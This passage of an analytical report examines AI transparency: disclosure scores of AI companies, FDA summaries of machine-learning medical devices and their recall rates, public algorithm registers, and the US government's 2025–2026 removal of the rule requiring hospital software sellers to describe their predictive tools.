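Part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the Index rather than in companies' openness. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing only companies scored in both years is fairer, though the new indicators affect their scores too. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

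Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The rise the year before was also partly real, since companies assessed in both of the first two editions published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked them for reports. Outside attention can evidently get companies to disclose more, but nothing obliged them to continue.

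### Public summaries of medical devices

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for all 168 machine learning devices that the agency authorized in 2024. About three quarters of the devices were for radiology.

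Forty-nine summaries, or 29 per cent, reported both sensitivity and specificity. The paper's discussion gives the share as less than a fifth, which contradicts its own count. Some summaries probably do not need both figures, because some devices do jobs such as sharpening an image, for which sensitivity means little. But a hospital often cannot learn from the summary how many cases a diagnostic device misses.

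Seventy-three summaries gave the sex of the patients in the tests, and 26 (15.5 per cent) gave their race or ethnicity. An earlier review of 692 devices found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6 per cent, so reporting has improved. But a summary that gives only the share of Black patients in a test does not show whether the device worked equally well for them, which would require separate results for each group.

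A wider study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), covered all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. It found a clinical performance study in the public documents for 505 of them. The documents gave sensitivity for only 183 of these devices, separate information on men and women for 145, and information by age group for 117. Only 12 of the studies were randomized trials, and the documents did not describe the design of more than half.

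Most of these devices reached the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not always require clinical tests. Almarie and colleagues found that makers used 141 older devices for this comparison in 2024, and that 50 of them were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Makers therefore often compared an AI product with one that did not use AI.

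Both studies count what the FDA makes public. The agency may have seen more, so a missing figure does not prove that a test was not done. Windecker and colleagues also recorded which devices the manufacturers later recalled, which allows a rough check of whether devices with reported evidence had fewer problems.

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
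| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. The studies probably don't explain the whole difference, and their publication is even less likely to. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Older devices have also had more time to develop problems. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar devices of the same age.

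### Registers of public algorithms

For policing, the nearest equivalent to the FDA's list is a public register of algorithms. Britain has a form for this, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers what a tool is, its purpose, its data and who is responsible for it. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. Police forces are not required to use it, but can publish records voluntarily.

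New York City's POST Act, a 2020 law, requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. In 2022, the department's inspector general concluded that the department had largely complied, but that its policies relied on general language and sometimes grouped several technologies together. The department could therefore largely comply with the law without giving an auditor much information.

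A register can at least show that a tool exists and who uses it. That would have helped in Chicago, where senior police staff did not know that the sheriff's office was using their risk scores. It would have helped less with the face searches on Britain's Police National Database, because the important fact there was the error rate, which had not been published.

### Thirty-one facts about each hospital tool

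The US government tried a different kind of disclosure for the many risk scores in hospital software that fall outside the FDA's review of devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96 per cent had it in 2021.

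From January 2025, sellers of certified software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog article on the rule. ONC called these facts source attributes, and many people compared them to a nutrition label. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what it predicts, its intended and unsuitable uses, and the data behind it. Sellers also had to make a plain-language description available on screen or through a link, and to manage the risks of their tools.

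The hospital audits suggest that a developer's description of its model is better at exposing a doubtful design than at showing how well the model will work on new patients. Hospitals could have learned from such a description that the score Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending, not illness. A description of Epic's first sepsis model would probably have repeated the company's own test results, which were well above the average in outside studies.

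### Why the government dropped the duty

ONC proposed to abolish the requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it began. It cited an executive order on removing barriers to AI, and argued that clinicians did not use the information, the expected benefits had not appeared, competitors outside the certification programme had no such duty, and the work of complying discouraged innovation.

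The evidence that clinicians did not use the disclosed information was weak. ONC relied on a letter from the EHR Association, whose members sell the software, saying that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background. The letter was written in April 2025, less than four months after the disclosure requirement took effect. ONC also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information. But it gave no figures for how often people opened the descriptions, so it showed only that usage data were missing.

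Such data can be collected. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC cites vendors' counts of the use of a feature that lets clinicians merge a patient's outside records with the hospital's own. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. A similar count for the AI descriptions would have been far more persuasive than the vendors' letter, although it would have excluded anyone who read the information in a purchasing document rather than in the software.

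The argument about the disclosure duty's benefits has a similar weakness because it relies on a forecast. When ONC introduced the duty, it estimated that disclosure could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models. In 2025 it wrote that it had found no research showing that the duty had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Such research takes time, because hospitals can take more than a year to replace a model and researchers then need to study the results. But the duty's defenders had no such research either.

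ONC's better point was that a technology company selling a sepsis model directly to hospitals could avoid a requirement that applied to Epic. That could be a reason to extend the requirement to everyone, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority to do so.

ONC published the final rule in October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven others. It still removed developers' duties to describe predictive tools and manage their risks. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

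Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. The cost of the AI descriptions alone, rather than this total, would be the figure to weigh against their benefits.

### Who was meant to read them

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because the descriptions were mainly useful to the hospital teams that buy software, approve it and watch for safety problems. This objection is strong, because a nurse responding to a sepsis alert can do little with a paragraph about training data, while a purchasing committee has more time and can refuse to buy the tool.

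The California Department of Justice (2026) told ONC that its inquiry contradicted the claim that nobody wanted the information. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased and said that trade secrecy kept important details from them. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. That check matters because the spending score was biased even though it did not use race.

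California also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90 per cent of the more than 150 members who answered a survey in 2025 rated transparency as important. Members of such a group are likely to think so, and they may value information without using it. Thirty-six health systems took part when the coalition introduced its own version of the descriptions, which is more telling because they had a choice. Neither fact shows that a hospital rejected a bad model, or tested a doubtful one, because of something it read.

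Both sides therefore had little evidence of whether readers used the descriptions. Instead of removing the requirement, ONC would have done better to ask vendors for usage figures and ask a sample of purchasing committees whether the descriptions had changed a decision. California suggested revising the descriptions if hospitals found them hard to use. It also pointed out that sellers can mislead buyers, citing a settlement in Texas over a health care AI company's false claims about its products. A required description would not prevent false claims, but it would give a hospital a written claim to test.

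ONC also answered that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that only the discrimination rules cover the many tools outside the FDA's authority. The studies of the FDA's public summaries show that even when the agency reviews a device, a hospital may not learn the device's sensitivity.

### Hospitals that test their own models

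A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large hospital groups can insist on this more easily than small ones. But even a full description cannot replace testing the model on the hospital's own patients.

The best figures on local testing come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They found that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 79 per cent of those hospitals got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent said they had evaluated them on their own data for accuracy, and 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to report local testing.

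The survey predates the disclosure duty, so it cannot show whether the descriptions encouraged more testing. It also relies on hospitals' own reports, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a full study to a quick look at some alerts. Even if their answers are accurate, about four in ten hospitals with predictive models did not report checking the models' accuracy locally. Hospitals with less money were less likely to test, and they probably also have the least power to get information written into a contract. The federal duty may have been more useful to them than to a university hospital with its own statisticians.

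Records of how staff respond to a model can reveal more than any description of it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, the Medicare pilot. In Texas the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84 per cent. Of the 38 requests in every 100 that the software had not approved, clinicians therefore approved 22, or 58 per cent. This is good evidence that the Texas reviewers were not simply endorsing the software's output. It does not show whether the reviewers or the software judged those 22 requests correctly, or how carefully anyone looked at the other 16.
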